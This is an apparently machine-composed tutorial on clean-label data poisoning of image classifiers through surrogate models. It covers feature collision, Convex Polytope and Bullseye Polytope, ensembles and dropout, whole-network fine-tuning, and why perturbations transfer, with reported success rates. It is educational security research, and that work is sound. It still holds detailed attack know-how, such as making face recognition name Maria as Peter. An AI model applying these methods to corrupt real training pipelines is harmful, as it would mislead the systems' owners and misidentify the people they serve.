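# Data poisoning through surrogate models when the attacker lacks the victim's training data

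## What is a poisoning perturbation, and what may the attacker know?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through the examples it learns from. The attacker adds or alters some of those examples, the owner trains the system on them without noticing, and the trained system makes the errors the attacker wanted. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled software that generated signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters, malware detectors and image classifiers followed. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) note in their survey, *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, that most of the literature now concerns images.

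Large training sets make such attacks practical. As models need more data, their makers automate and outsource its collection, and no trustworthy person supervises it, according to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020). *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) describes how an attacker may only need to put images on the web and wait for a scraper to collect them.

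An attacker who could see the victim's network and all its data could simulate the training run and adjust the poisons until they worked. Outsiders seldom have that access, but they can train a surrogate model, a stand-in network, on their own data. They adjust the poisons against it and hope for transfer, meaning that the poisons also work on the victim model. Cinà and colleagues credit earlier teams led by Nelson and by Biggio with introducing surrogates to poisoning research. Both teams assumed that the attacker could draw substitute data from the same distribution as the victim's, meaning the same kind of source in the same proportions. Much later work kept that assumption, which is separate from assuming that the attacker knows the victim's network.

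### How a classifier learns

A face recognition company, for example, collects photographs from many people, labels each with the name of the person shown, and wants a network that can name the person in a new photograph. The network is a long calculation that turns pixel values into a score for each name. It uses a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters and usually written θ.

The loss measures how wrong the network is on one photograph. It is near zero when the right name gets almost all of the score, and large when the right name gets little. Training changes θ to lower the average loss over the training photographs. The gradient is a list with one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter grew slightly. Each training step uses the gradient to move every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The company repeats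 this step many thousands of times on small batches of photographs.

We can also compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image while holding θ fixed. This gradient shows which pixels to brighten or darken to raise or lower the loss.

An evasion attack uses that pixel gradient directly to alter a photograph given to a trained model, whose parameters stay fixed. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) defines the task as a search for an altered input, within a set distance of the original, that makes the loss for the true label as large as possible. In a poisoning attack, the altered photographs go into the training data, so the model's parameters depend on what the attacker did. The photograph that the system later gets wrong needs no alteration, which suits an attacker who has no control over that input. *Technical Report* (Suciu, Mărginean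 and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a developer who wants a malware detector to block a competitor's harmless app.

Poisoning is also harder than evasion, for two reasons given by Zhu and colleagues. An evasion attacker may not know the victim model's decision boundary (the dividing line between its classes), but that boundary is already fixed, whereas a poisoner has to predict the boundary that will form after the model trains on the poisons. The poisoner also cannot count on sending test queries to the victim model beforehand.

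### Three goals

A targeted attack concerns one image. Suppose the attacker wants the company's system to identify a particular photograph of Maria as Peter. Maria's photograph is the target image and Peter is the attack class. The attacker also wants the system to keep identifying everybody else correctly, so that the company sees nothing odd in its accuracy tests.

A backdoor attack teaches a model to respond to a trigger, for example by identifying anyone who wears a certain pair of sunglasses as Peter. NIST mentions an experiment in which Wenger and colleagues poisoned face-recognition systems using sunglasses and earrings as triggers. The attacker must influence both the training photographs and the ones the system sees later. An availability attack, which many papers call indiscriminate, lowers overall accuracy until the service is of little use. It is usually the easiest attack to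 notice because the company's ordinary accuracy figures fall.

Targeted poisoning would be simple if the attacker could also write the labels. A few copies of Maria's photograph labeled as Peter might be enough. For that reason, according to NIST, researchers mostly study targeted attacks in the clean-label setting, where the company's own staff label each picture. The attacker adds a poisoning perturbation to each of several genuine photographs of Peter, called base images. The perturbations are too faint to make the staff suspicious, so they correctly label the altered photographs as Peter.

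### A problem in two levels

The targeted, clean-label version of the attacker's task looks like this:

$$\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell(x_t, y_a;\theta^*)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*\in\arg\min_{\theta}\Big[\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ell(x,y;\theta)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i;\theta)\Big]$$

The right-hand part is the victim's training. D is the company's clean data, which consists of photographs x with names y, and ℓ is the loss. The n base images are x₁ to xₙ, their correct names are y₁ to yₙ, and δᵢ is the perturbation added to the i-th image. The victim tries to minimize the total loss on clean photographs and poisons, and θ* stands for the parameters it ends up with. The left-hand part is the attacker's choice. The attacker wants the set of perturbations δ, within the permitted range Δ, that gives the trained network a low loss on the target image x_t (Maria's photograph) when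 the label is the attack class y_a (Peter).

For a backdoor, images that carry the trigger replace x_t. For an availability attack, the attacker maximises the loss on clean photographs. Cinà and colleagues express all three goals in one formula of this form, with an extra term for attackers who want to preserve the victim's general accuracy.

The difficulty lies in the link between the levels. To improve a perturbation by gradient steps, the attacker needs to know how the loss on Maria's photograph responds to δ, and δ acts on it only through θ*:

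$$\nabla_{\delta}\,\ell(x_t,y_a;\theta^*)=\Big(\frac{\partial\theta^*}{\partial\delta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\theta}\,\ell(x_t,y_a;\theta^*)$$

The second factor is an ordinary gradient. The first describes how the outcome of the training run would change if one pixel of one poison changed. Computing it exactly requires inverting a matrix of second derivatives. Cinà and colleagues note that the time this takes grows with the cube of the number of parameters, so a network with ten times as many parameters takes a thousand times as long. Practical attacks on deep networks therefore use approximations.

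The formula also assumes that the attacker has the exact target image. Cinà and colleagues consider this one of the field's unrealistic practices, since the poisons in several well-known attacks are computed for one image file and then tested on the same file. A door camera would photograph Maria afresh each time, in different light, so a poison that works on the file may fail at the door. A service that accepts uploaded pictures is closer to what researchers have tested.

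### The size limit

Δ is usually a limit on each pixel. A digital photograph stores each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for the brightness of red, green and blue. A limit of ε = 8 lets the attacker raise or lower each number by at most 8, about 3% of the full range, so a red value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128.

Papers set very different values for the perturbation limit, ε. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) compared four attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. For three of the attacks, the tightest limits in the original papers were 8, 16 and 25.5 (a tenth of the pixel range). The fourth had no hard limit, only a penalty for straying from the base image. Some of the supposedly clean poisons were visibly altered, and one that began as a picture of a cat was no longer recognisable. Every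 attack became less effective when the team limited it to 8, so a success rate means little unless ε is reported with it.

A second limit is the number of poisons n, usually given as a percentage of the training set. Schwarzschild and colleagues found this percentage a poor measure, because the same value can give very different success rates in data sets of different sizes. A stronger attacker may replace up to n training examples with anything, without staying near an original. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) treats bounded perturbation and free replacement as separate threats.

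### How the victim trains

A network of this kind has two parts. The feature extractor turns a photograph into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer turns the features into a score for each name. The company can train these parts in three ways.

The victim can download a pretrained feature extractor, freeze it, and fit only a new last layer to its own photographs. This takes little computation and is common in industry when labelled data is scarce. The victim can also fine-tune the whole network, starting from the downloaded parameters and letting all of them change. Or it can train from scratch, starting from random parameters. Cinà and colleagues, however, use "fine-tuning" for the frozen case, which Zhu and colleagues call "transfer learning".

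Freezing the extractor changes what the attacker has to guess. The features of Maria's photograph then don't depend on which pictures the company collects, so an attacker who downloads the same extractor can compute them exactly. If the company instead trains the extractor on its data D, every photograph in D influences those features, including photographs the attacker has never seen.

### White, gray and black boxes

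Security researchers classify attackers by how much they know. In NIST's definitions, a white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters (settings such as the size of a training step). A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about the system but may be able to query the trained model. A gray-box attacker's knowledge falls between these two. For example, the attacker may know the architecture but not the parameters, know the model and its parameters but not the training data, or have data distributed like the training data.

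White-box attackers are useful as a worst case. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* assumes they know even the parameter values at every training step. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) adopts the white-box setting on the grounds that attacks through surrogates "suffer a severe performance drop".

Papers define these labels differently. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020), a paper on targeted attacks, calls an attack "white-box" when the victim uses the same feature extractor as the attacker and "black-box" when it uses a different one, regardless of what the attacker knows about the data. The black-box attacker of Demontis and colleagues knows neither the training data nor the type of classifier, but ideally gathers substitute data from the same distribution, which NIST would class as gray-box. In *The Eminence in Shadow*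 (2025), a paper on backdoors, the step from gray-box to black-box removes the attacker's knowledge of the task, the model family and the data all at once. *SoK* (2025), a survey of backdoor defences, defines gray-box as anything that is neither white-box nor black-box. *FRAME* (2025), a framework for assessing risk, lists black-box poisoning with the training data and black-box poisoning with surrogate data as separate attacks. An experiment can therefore be black-box by its own definition even though the surrogate is trained on the victim's own training data. When an experiment removes several kinds of knowledge together, a fall in the attack's success cannot be attributed to any one of them.

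Suciu and colleagues proposed a cleaner scheme called FAIL, which grades the attacker separately on features, algorithm, instances (the training examples) and leverage (which features the attacker can change). They observed that work on transfer often varied only the algorithm, although security firms are more inclined to keep their features secret than their algorithms. To grade the attacker on instances, they ask whether the attacker knows all, part or none of the training set, and whether the attacker's examples are enough to train a robust classifier.

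### What "no training data" can mean

The attacker's data can relate to the victim's in several ways. In the formula, the victim's training loss is a sum over D, and the surrogate's loss is a sum over some other collection. If the collections partly overlap, the sums share terms. If they contain different examples from the same source, the sums share no terms, but their averages should be close. Demontis and colleagues used this arrangement in an evasion experiment on handwritten eights and nines, with 5,900 images for the victim and 5,900 different ones for the surrogate. If the attacker's data comes from another source, with other cameras and lighting, the averages differ. If it has other classes, the surrogate may have no output for "Peter". An attacker with no data has to use someone else's network or a method that needs none.

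Papers use conflicting terms for these cases. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of evasion attacks, measure overlap between distributions, so an attacker who draws fresh examples from the victim's source has "complete overlap" even if the two datasets share no photographs. Duddu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a study of attackers who cooperate, treat overlap with the training data and similarity of distribution as separate factors, so the same attacker has no overlap. They add that in practice an attacker's data typically does not overlap with the victim's.

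| What the attacker holds | At the face-recognition company | Nearest term in Suya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the victim's examples | A leaked part of the collection, plus similar photographs | Complete overlap |
| Disjoint examples, same source | Other photographs of the same people from the same upload service | Complete overlap |
| Another source | Press photographs of the same people | Partial overlap |
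| Other classes | Photographs of people the company has never enrolled | Partial or no overlap |
| No data | Nothing but the poisons | No overlap, by convention |

The attacker's data may come from a different source than the victim's, cover different classes, or both. The attacker also needs enough data, because a handful of photographs will not train a useful surrogate even if they match the victim's perfectly. Suya and colleagues judge that the most realistic attacker has plenty of data that is only somewhat similar to the victim's. Among the 164 evasion attacks they surveyed, they found none designed for this attacker. Their reasoning about what data outsiders can collect also applies to poisoning.

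An attacker who does not know the victim's training set may still have data that overlaps with it. In *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (2026), the attacker computes features in nearly the same way as the defender but cannot see the defender's private training set, and works from public files. The defender's system draws new training examples from the same pool as those files, so some of the attacker's data may end up in the victim's training set without either side arranging it.

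A poisoner always knows some of the training data, because the poisons are part of it. The attacker targeting the face-recognition company knows the altered photographs of Peter exactly and can include them when training a surrogate. "Disjoint" can therefore only refer to the clean remainder, D in the formula. Even the attacker's knowledge of the poisons is incomplete, because the company may discard some of them, crop them or label them unexpectedly.

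When the company starts from a downloaded network, the attacker may lack the data used to pretrain the feature extractor, the data used to train the last layer, or both. For example, the extractor may have been trained on a public collection of faces, while the photographs for the last layer are private. Or the attacker may have scraped the same customer photographs as the company but not know which pretrained network it chose. Cinà and colleagues define the attacker's knowledge in the fine-tuning setting by the fine-tuning data alone, so a paper that uses this definition can call the training data unknown even if the attacker knows the extractor perfectly. Suya and colleagues argue that an attacker who has no examples but downloads a model trained on data much like the victim's still benefits from that data.

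Early poisoning experiments rarely kept pretraining and fine-tuning data separate. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that three of the four attacks they reproduced had originally used CIFAR-10 for pretraining and all or part of it again for fine-tuning. In the team's reproductions of those set-ups, the attacks succeeded 69% to 92% of the time, but the victim's feature extractor had already been trained on all the fine-tuning images except the poisons.

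## How are poisons built for a network the attacker has never seen?

The two-level problem becomes much easier when the victim freezes a pretrained feature extractor and trains only the last layer. The attacker can then treat photographs as points in a space with one axis per feature, and place the poisons so that Maria's photograph ends up on Peter's side of the last layer's decision boundary.

Researchers proposed three attacks of this kind between 2018 and 2020: feature collision, Convex Polytope and Bullseye Polytope. They remain in use as test cases. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, treats feature collision and Bullseye Polytope as representative attacks, along with gradient matching, which works on networks trained from scratch.

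### Feature collision

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, placed the poison on top of the target image in feature space. The attacker starts from a base image x_b of Peter and solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\varphi(x_b+\delta)-\varphi(x_t)\|^2+\beta\,\|\delta\|^2$$

Here φ(x) is the list of features the extractor computes for an image x, and x_t is Maria's photograph. The first term is the squared distance between the poison's features and Maria's. The second keeps the poison close to the base image in pixels, so a person still sees Peter. β sets the balance between the terms. Versions with a hard pixel limit drop the second term and clip the image after every step.

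The algorithm alternates between two steps. The first is a gradient step of size λ that changes the pixels to bring the image's features closer to Maria's. The second replaces the resulting image x̂ with a weighted average of x̂ and the base image x_b, (x̂ + λβx_b)/(1 + λβ), which pulls the pixels back towards Peter's.

Before training on this poison, the victim's network would classify it as Maria. The company's staff label it Peter, and training rotates the decision boundary until the poison lies on Peter's side. Maria's photograph has almost the same features, so it ends up on Peter's side too. The photograph is not in the training set, so training does not correct the error.

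Shafahi and colleagues tested this on InceptionV3, a large pretrained image network, with a new last layer trained to distinguish dogs from fish. The training set contained 1,800 clean photographs and one poison. They ran the attack 1,099 times, each with a different test image as the target, and it succeeded every time. An earlier method by Koh and Liang had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task. The attack rotated the decision boundary by 23 degrees on average but lowered accuracy on the test images by only about 0.2%.

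The attack achieved a perfect score partly because the last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it could fit all of them, including the poison. With far more examples than weights, training might leave the poison on the wrong side of the decision boundary, and the attack would fail.

This attacker knew nothing about the clean photographs used to train the last layer, but knew the extractor exactly. Poisoning is harder when the attacker has never seen the extractor.

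### Why a collision fails on another network

Every trained network has its own feature space, so two networks that both recognise Peter may compute different features, or even a different number of them. Zhu and colleagues point out that a small distance between poison and target in one network does not guarantee a small distance in another. In the victim's network, the altered photograph of Peter may lie among the other photographs of Peter, far from Maria. As described earlier, the boundary is also not yet fixed, and the poisoner cannot count on access to test queries.

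A poison may fail even when its features are close to the target's. Suppose each photograph had only two features, with Maria's at (0, 0) and a poison at (0, 0.5). A horizontal boundary at height 0.25 would separate them, and adding more poisons above Maria's photograph would not prevent this. Zhu and colleagues draw a similar case, in which a linear classifier still classifies the target correctly even though the target's nearest neighbours are the two poisons.

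One remedy is to make each poison's features match the target's in several surrogates at once. Zhu and colleagues built this version as a baseline for their own attack. It minimises the sum of the squared feature distances between every poison and the target across all the surrogates. Each poison then has to match the target on hundreds or thousands of features per network, and the optimiser often achieves this by adding visible parts of the target to the poison image. In one of their examples, meant to get a fish classified as a hook, a fish's tail appeared in one photograph of a hook and almost a whole fish in another, which a human labeller would probably notice.

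### Surrounding the target

Zhu and colleagues instead proposed Convex Polytope, an attack that lets the poisons lie some distance from the target as long as they surround it. This means that the target's features lie inside the convex hull of the poisons' features, which is the set of all their weighted averages with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The convex hull of three points in a plane is the triangle between them, and for more points in more dimensions it is a polytope.

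With n poisons and m surrogates, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\{\delta_i\},\{c^{(s)}\}}\ \frac12\sum_{s=1}^{m}\frac{\big\|\varphi^{(s)}(x_t)-\sum_{i=1}^{n}c^{(s)}_i\,\varphi^{(s)}(x_i+\delta_i)\big\|^2}{\|\varphi^{(s)}(x_t)\|^2}$$

subject to non-negative weights that sum to 1 in each surrogate, and to the pixel limit ε on every perturbation. The numerator measures how far the target's features are from a weighted average of the poisons' features in surrogate s. The denominator stops a network with large feature values from dominating the sum. Each surrogate has its own weights, so the target may sit in a different part of the polytope in each network.

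The justification is the paper's Proposition 1. Write p₁ to pₙ for the poisons' features and t for the target's, all in one network. The proposition says that the following statements are equivalent:

- Every linear classifier that assigns all the poisons to Peter also assigns t to Peter.
- t lies in the convex hull of p₁ to pₙ.

To prove it, we first suppose that t lies in the hull. A linear classifier assigns a point z to Peter when Peter's score is higher than that of every other name k. For each k, this means w_k·z + b_k > 0, where w_k and b_k are Peter's parameters minus those of k. Every poison satisfies these inequalities. If we multiply the inequality for each pᵢ by its weight cᵢ and add the results, we get the same inequality with t in place of z, because the weights sum to 1. The classifier therefore assigns t to Peter.

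Now suppose that t lies outside the hull, and let u be the point of the hull nearest to t. A step from u towards any poison pᵢ stays inside the hull, so it cannot lead closer to t, and therefore (u − t)·(pᵢ − u) ≥ 0. Replacing pᵢ with t gives (u − t)·(t − u) = −‖u − t‖², which is negative. The boundary through the midpoint between u and t, perpendicular to the line joining them, therefore has all the poisons on one side and t on the other. A classifier with that boundary assigns the poisons to Peter and the target to someone else.

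The guarantee holds only if the victim's last layer classifies all the poisons as Peter and the target lies in the hull in the victim's feature space. The attacker can't check either condition. In the failed attacks that *Bullseye Polytope* examined, the usual cause of failure was a few genuine images of the target's true class that lay close to the target in the fine-tuning data. These images kept the target in its true class and, in most cases, also drew some of the poisons into that class.

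The attack may still work when the target lies just outside the poisons' convex hull. Zhu and colleagues assume that it does if the target is within some distance ρ. Feature collision then needs the target to be within ρ of one of the poisons, while Convex Polytope needs it to be within ρ of any point in the hull, which is a larger region.

The attack finds poisons and weights by turns. Each round has three steps:

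1. With the poisons fixed, find the best weights for each surrogate. This takes repeated gradient steps, after each of which the algorithm moves the weights to the nearest set that is non-negative and sums to 1.
2. With the weights fixed, take one gradient step on the pixels of all the poisons, using every surrogate.
3. Clip each poison to within ε of its base image.

Zhu and colleagues ran up to 4,000 rounds. They expected the first step, the search for weights, to take little computation, since with five poisons it adjusts only five numbers per surrogate. But *Bullseye Polytope* found that with 18 surrogates, making five poisons for a single target took about 17 hours, including 15 for the search for weights. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* left Convex Polytope out of its experiments because one attack took more than an hour in its set-up, compared with 100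 seconds for Bullseye Polytope and 40 for feature collision.

### Moving the target to the centre

Convex Polytope's loss falls to zero as soon as the target is anywhere in the hull, including on its edge. The optimiser then has no reason to move the target further in, and in practice the target tends to end up near the edge. Bullseye Polytope fixes every weight at 1/n:

$$\min_{\{\delta_i\}}\ \frac12\sum_{s=1}^{m}\frac{\big\|\varphi^{(s)}(x_t)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varphi^{(s)}(x_i+\delta_i)\big\|^2}{\|\varphi^{(s)}(x_t)\|^2}$$

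The target's features now have to match the unweighted average of the poisons' features, which is the centre of the polytope. This removes the search for weights, which cut the time for 4,000 rounds from 1,002 minutes to 47.

A two-dimensional example shows the benefit of centring the target. Suppose three poisons lie at (−2, −1), (2, −1) and (0, 2) in the surrogate's feature space. Their average is (0, 0), which is 1 unit from the lower edge of the triangle and about 1.11 units from the other two edges. A target at this centre therefore stays inside the triangle under any shift shorter than 1. Convex Polytope's loss is also zero for a target at (0, −1), halfway along the lower edge, since weights of ½, ½ and 0 reproduce that point, but any downward shift moves that target outside the triangle.

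Suppose the victim's network places each target 0.6 lower, relative to the poisons, than the surrogate did. The centred target moves to (0, −0.6), and every linear classifier that assigns the three poisons to Peter still assigns this target to Peter. The other target moves to (0, −1.6), where a boundary at height −1.3 would separate it from all three poisons.

A two-dimensional picture makes the attack look more reliable than it is. Five poisons span at most four dimensions, while a feature extractor may output hundreds or thousands of features. The polytope therefore has no thickness in most directions, and almost any shift in the target's features moves the target outside it. Centring the target protects against only the part of the shift that lies within the polytope's own dimensions. For the rest, the attacker depends on the decision boundary being some distance away.

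Equal weights have another advantage, which does not depend on the shape of the polytope. The victim's network displaces each poison's features by some error. If these errors are independent and similar in size, they partly cancel in the average, and they cancel most when the weights are equal. With five equally weighted poisons, the average is off by about 0.45 times the error of a single poison, compared with 0.71 times if two poisons share all the weight equally.

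To test whether the gain came from centring or merely from fixing the weights in advance, *Bullseye Polytope* compared equal weights with nine sets of unequal ones, ranked by entropy, a measure of how evenly the weights are spread. More even weights generally gave higher success rates, especially on architectures absent from the surrogates. Five equal weights have an entropy of 2.32, the highest possible, while the weights found by Convex Polytope averaged about 1.70.

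The paper also corrects Zhu and colleagues' description of feature collision with several surrogates as Convex Polytope with equal weights. In the triangle above, the equal-weight loss is zero although every poison is at least 2 units from the target. The collision loss adds the three squared distances, giving 5 + 5 + 4 = 14 before division by the target's length. It falls to zero only if every poison moves onto the target.

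The attack only needs a point to aim at, and that point can be the average of several photographs of the same person or object. This partly solves the problem of the door camera. *Bullseye Polytope* tested the approach on 14 cars photographed from all sides. Five poisons computed from five views of a car succeeded on 49.56% of the views the attacker had not used, over 16 percentage points more than five poisons computed from a single view.

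### Several surrogates and random dropout

All the attacks that target unseen extractors minimise the sum of a loss over many surrogate networks. A perturbation can lower the loss on one network by exploiting a peculiarity of that network, but with 18 surrogates this reduces the total only slightly, because the loss on the other 17 doesn't fall. Minimising the sum therefore tends to produce perturbations that work on most of the surrogates, and these are also more likely to work on a network the attacker has never seen.

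Memory limits how many networks an attacker can use at once, so Zhu and colleagues add variety with dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units. In each round, the algorithm switches off every unit in the layers that use dropout with probability p and multiplies the outputs of the remaining units by 1/(1 − p) to keep the expected total unchanged. Each round therefore optimizes the poisons against a slightly different set of networks. In loss curves for one target image, dropout lowered the loss in the victim networks, most clearly for Convex Polytope.

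Dropout makes the poisons' features change from round to round. The Bullseye Polytope attack has no adjustable weights to compensate for these changes, so its loss fluctuates more. *Bullseye Polytope* deals with this by computing the features several times per round and using the mean. Averaging three draws instead of using one raised the success rate by 8.5 percentage points when the victim fine-tuned the whole network.

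An attacker with only one surrogate does far worse. In the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, all the feature extractors were trained on CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The victim then trained its last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, including 25 poisons with a pixel limit of 8. Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85% of the time when the victim used the attacker's network, a ResNet-18, and 8.5% of the time when the victim used either of two other architectures.

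*Bullseye Polytope* retested those poisons on another ResNet-18 whose parameters the attacker had not seen, and the success rate was 10%. Both networks had the same architecture, so an unknown architecture cannot explain most of the drop. Different parameters alone are enough to defeat poisons fitted to a single network.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also compared one surrogate with several, using larger numbers of poisons. The table gives success rates on architectures other than the attacker's main one, under what they call black-box conditions.

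| Poisons among 2,500 images | Feature collision, one surrogate | Feature collision, several | Convex Polytope, one surrogate | Convex Polytope, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7% | 19.5% | 8% | 22% |
| 100 | 5% | 33% | 2.5% | 28% |
| 250 | 17% | 69% | 5% | 37% |

Using several surrogates helped both attacks at every size. With 250 poisons, feature collision did much better than Convex Polytope, the opposite of what Zhu and colleagues found with five, possibly because feature collision places all its poisons close to the target, where many of them together can outweigh the genuine images nearby. But 250 poisons would be every image of the attack class in that training set, and Schwarzschild and colleagues consider even 25 a large number for a realistic attacker.

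### Results when surrogate and victim share pretraining data

*Bullseye Polytope* used the same main test as Zhu and colleagues. Both teams pretrained the surrogates and victims on the same 48,000 CIFAR-10 images. They then froze each victim's extractor and fitted a last layer to 500 other images, 50 from each class. Five of the 500 were poisons, which were ship images altered to make the victim classify one particular frog image as a ship. Both teams repeated the attack with 50 different frog images.

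The 18 surrogates covered six architectures, with three dropout settings for each. The victims used the same six architectures, though they started training from different random seeds, and two that were new to the attacker, ResNet18 and DenseNet121.

Feature collision with several surrogates never succeeded more than half the time on any victim, while Convex Polytope approached or exceeded 50% on most of them. For a shorter run of 800 rounds, *Bullseye Polytope* reports average success rates across all eight victims of 42.5% for its own attack and 37.25% for Convex Polytope. Doubling the number of poisons to ten raised these rates to 57.75% and 51.25%. In these runs, centring added about five or six percentage points, and doubling the poisons added about fifteen.

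The choice of frogs and ships does not seem to have inflated the attack's overall success rate. *Bullseye Polytope* also tested all 90 pairs of classes, with five target images each, and about 41% of the 3,600 attempts succeeded. Success varied widely between pairs, and only 59 of 360 attempts worked when the attack class was airplane.

Other features of the test did favour the attacker. The pixel limit was 25.5; with a limit of about 8, Bullseye Polytope's success rate was 33%. How the networks are trained also matters. Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced attacks in which the attacker had the victim's own network. When they switched to a more common training method and added random crops and flips of the training images, feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 51%, and Convex Polytope's from 88% to less than 20%.

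Success also depends on the target image. With a frozen extractor, *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* found both feature collision and Bullseye Polytope much less effective on images that clean networks classify correctly throughout training. An average success rate over 50 frog images is therefore a poor guide to the chances against one chosen photograph, such as Maria's.

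All the success rates in the frog test come from surrogates that were pretrained on exactly the same images as the victim's extractor. Success rates are much lower when the surrogate and the extractor share no pretraining images.

### When the victim fine-tunes the whole network

If the company fine-tunes the whole network, the features change as it trains on the poisons. Shafahi and colleagues observed this in a small CIFAR-10 network, using a poisoned frog whose features matched those of an airplane. Training changed the early layers until the poison's features were back among those of the frogs, while the airplane's stayed among those of the other airplanes. The boundary in the last layer hardly turned. The match had relied on flaws in the early layers, which training on the correctly labelled poison repaired.

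The attack used about 50 poisons made from different base images, each with a faint copy of the target laid over it at 30% opacity. The network then had to separate the target from many varied images that all contained part of it. The attack made a bird pass for a dog in about 60% of attempts. For airplanes passed off as frogs, the success rate was 53% on random targets and 70% on the airplanes that the network had classified with least confidence. In these experiments, the attacker still knew the network the victim started from.

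To attack unseen networks, Zhu and colleagues match features at several depths. They divide each surrogate into blocks and add a Convex Polytope loss for the output of every block, with separate weights for each. If the poisons surround the target only in the final features, retraining can separate them from it using differences that remain in earlier layers. Matching the earlier layers too reduces these differences. It also makes the poisons work on networks of several depths, much as adding surrogates would.

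Experiments support this, using 12 surrogate networks of four architectures and otherwise the same victims and poisoning test as before. Poisons that matched only the final features almost never worked, and they failed completely on ResNet50 even though that architecture was among the surrogates. Poisons that matched features at several depths succeeded more than 60% of the time on all four surrogate architectures. *Bullseye Polytope* applied the same idea. After 1,500 rounds, it beat Convex Polytope by an average of 18.25 percentage points, or 26.75 with three dropout draws per round, so centring mattered more here than with a frozen extractor.

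GoogLeNet was the exception. Zhu and colleagues found it very difficult to poison under whole-network fine-tuning, and neither Convex Polytope nor Bullseye Polytope transferred to it in the later paper. Both teams attributed this to its design, which differs more from the surrogates' designs than those of the other victims do. MobileNetV2 was also absent from the surrogates, yet Bullseye Polytope transferred to it, so absence alone can't explain GoogLeNet's resistance. Neither team repeated the test with GoogLeNet among the surrogates, so it is unclear whether an attacker who guessed the architecture would have succeeded.

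## Why do networks trained on different data respond to the same perturbation?

In the frog and ship tests, the surrogates and the victim's feature extractor had learned from the same images, which is an obvious reason for them to respond alike to an altered photograph. An attacker who lacks those images needs another reason to expect transfer. Most research on this question concerns evasion attacks, which are easier to analyse. Demontis and colleagues analysed evasion first, then applied the same argument to poisoning.

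### A linear estimate of transfer

Take an image x with the true label y. The attacker wants to raise the victim's loss on it by adding a perturbation δ of length at most ε, where length means ordinary straight-line distance. Let g be the victim's pixel gradient at x and ĝ the surrogate's. For a small δ, we can treat the victim's loss as a straight slope:

$$\ell(x+\delta,y;\theta)\approx\ell(x,y;\theta)+\delta^{\top}g$$

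The attacker would like to make δᵀg as large as possible but knows only ĝ, and so maximises δᵀĝ instead. The best choice points along ĝ and uses the whole permitted length, which gives δ̂ = εĝ/‖ĝ‖. Substituting this into the first formula gives the rise in the victim's loss:

$$\Delta\ell\approx\varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g^{\top}g}{\|\hat g\|}=\varepsilon\,\|g\|\,\cos(\hat g,g)$$

The rise equals the perturbation's size limit times the size of the victim's gradient times the gradient alignment. The size of the surrogate's gradient cancels out, so only its direction affects the rise.

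Suppose an image has two pixels, the victim's gradient is (3, 4) and the surrogate's gradient points along (1, 0). The victim's gradient has length 5, and the cosine of the angle between the two gradients is 0.6. If the perturbation can have length at most 0.1, the surrogate attack raises the victim's loss by 0.1 × 5 × 0.6 = 0.3. An attacker who knew the victim's gradient could raise it by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The surrogate attack therefore keeps 60% of the white-box effect, a fraction equal to the cosine. If the two gradients were at right angles, the surrogate attack would not raise the victim's loss.

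Image attacks usually limit the change to each pixel separately, so the attacker moves every pixel by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of the surrogate's gradient. The white-box rise in loss for the victim gradient (3, 4) becomes 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7. A surrogate gradient of (5, 1) has the right signs and produces the full rise, although its alignment is only about 0.75. A surrogate gradient of (5, −1) has one wrong sign and lowers the victim's loss by 0.1, even though its alignment is still positive, at 0.43. Alignment is therefore a rough guide under a pixel limit, and it matters more that the two gradients agree in sign at the pixels to which the victim is most sensitive.

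The size of the victim's gradient depends largely on regularisation, a penalty during training that keeps the parameters small and the resulting function smooth. The gradient's size does not depend on the attacker. Demontis and colleagues call weakly regularised models complex and strongly regularised models simple. In their experiments, complex victims had larger gradients and were easier to attack than simple victims of the same type, for both evasion and poisoning.

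### Redrawing the training set

Their third quantity is the variance of the surrogate's loss at a given point when the attacker trains the surrogate again on a fresh training set D̂ from the same source:

$$V=\operatorname{Var}_{\hat D}\big[\,\ell(x,y;\hat\theta(\hat D))\,\big]$$

The variation in loss between training sets was estimated from ten such sets. Suppose that three training sets give losses of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 on an altered image when the surrogate is simple, and 4.0, 0.5 and 1.5 when it is complex. Both average 2. An attacker who holds only the first set will think the complex surrogate has produced a much better attack, because its loss is 4.0 rather than 1.9, but that high loss is specific to the first set.

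Even when the attacker's and victim's training sets are disjoint, both are draws from the same source. When the loss varies widely between draws, the attacker's optimiser tends to find maxima that the victim's loss doesn't have.

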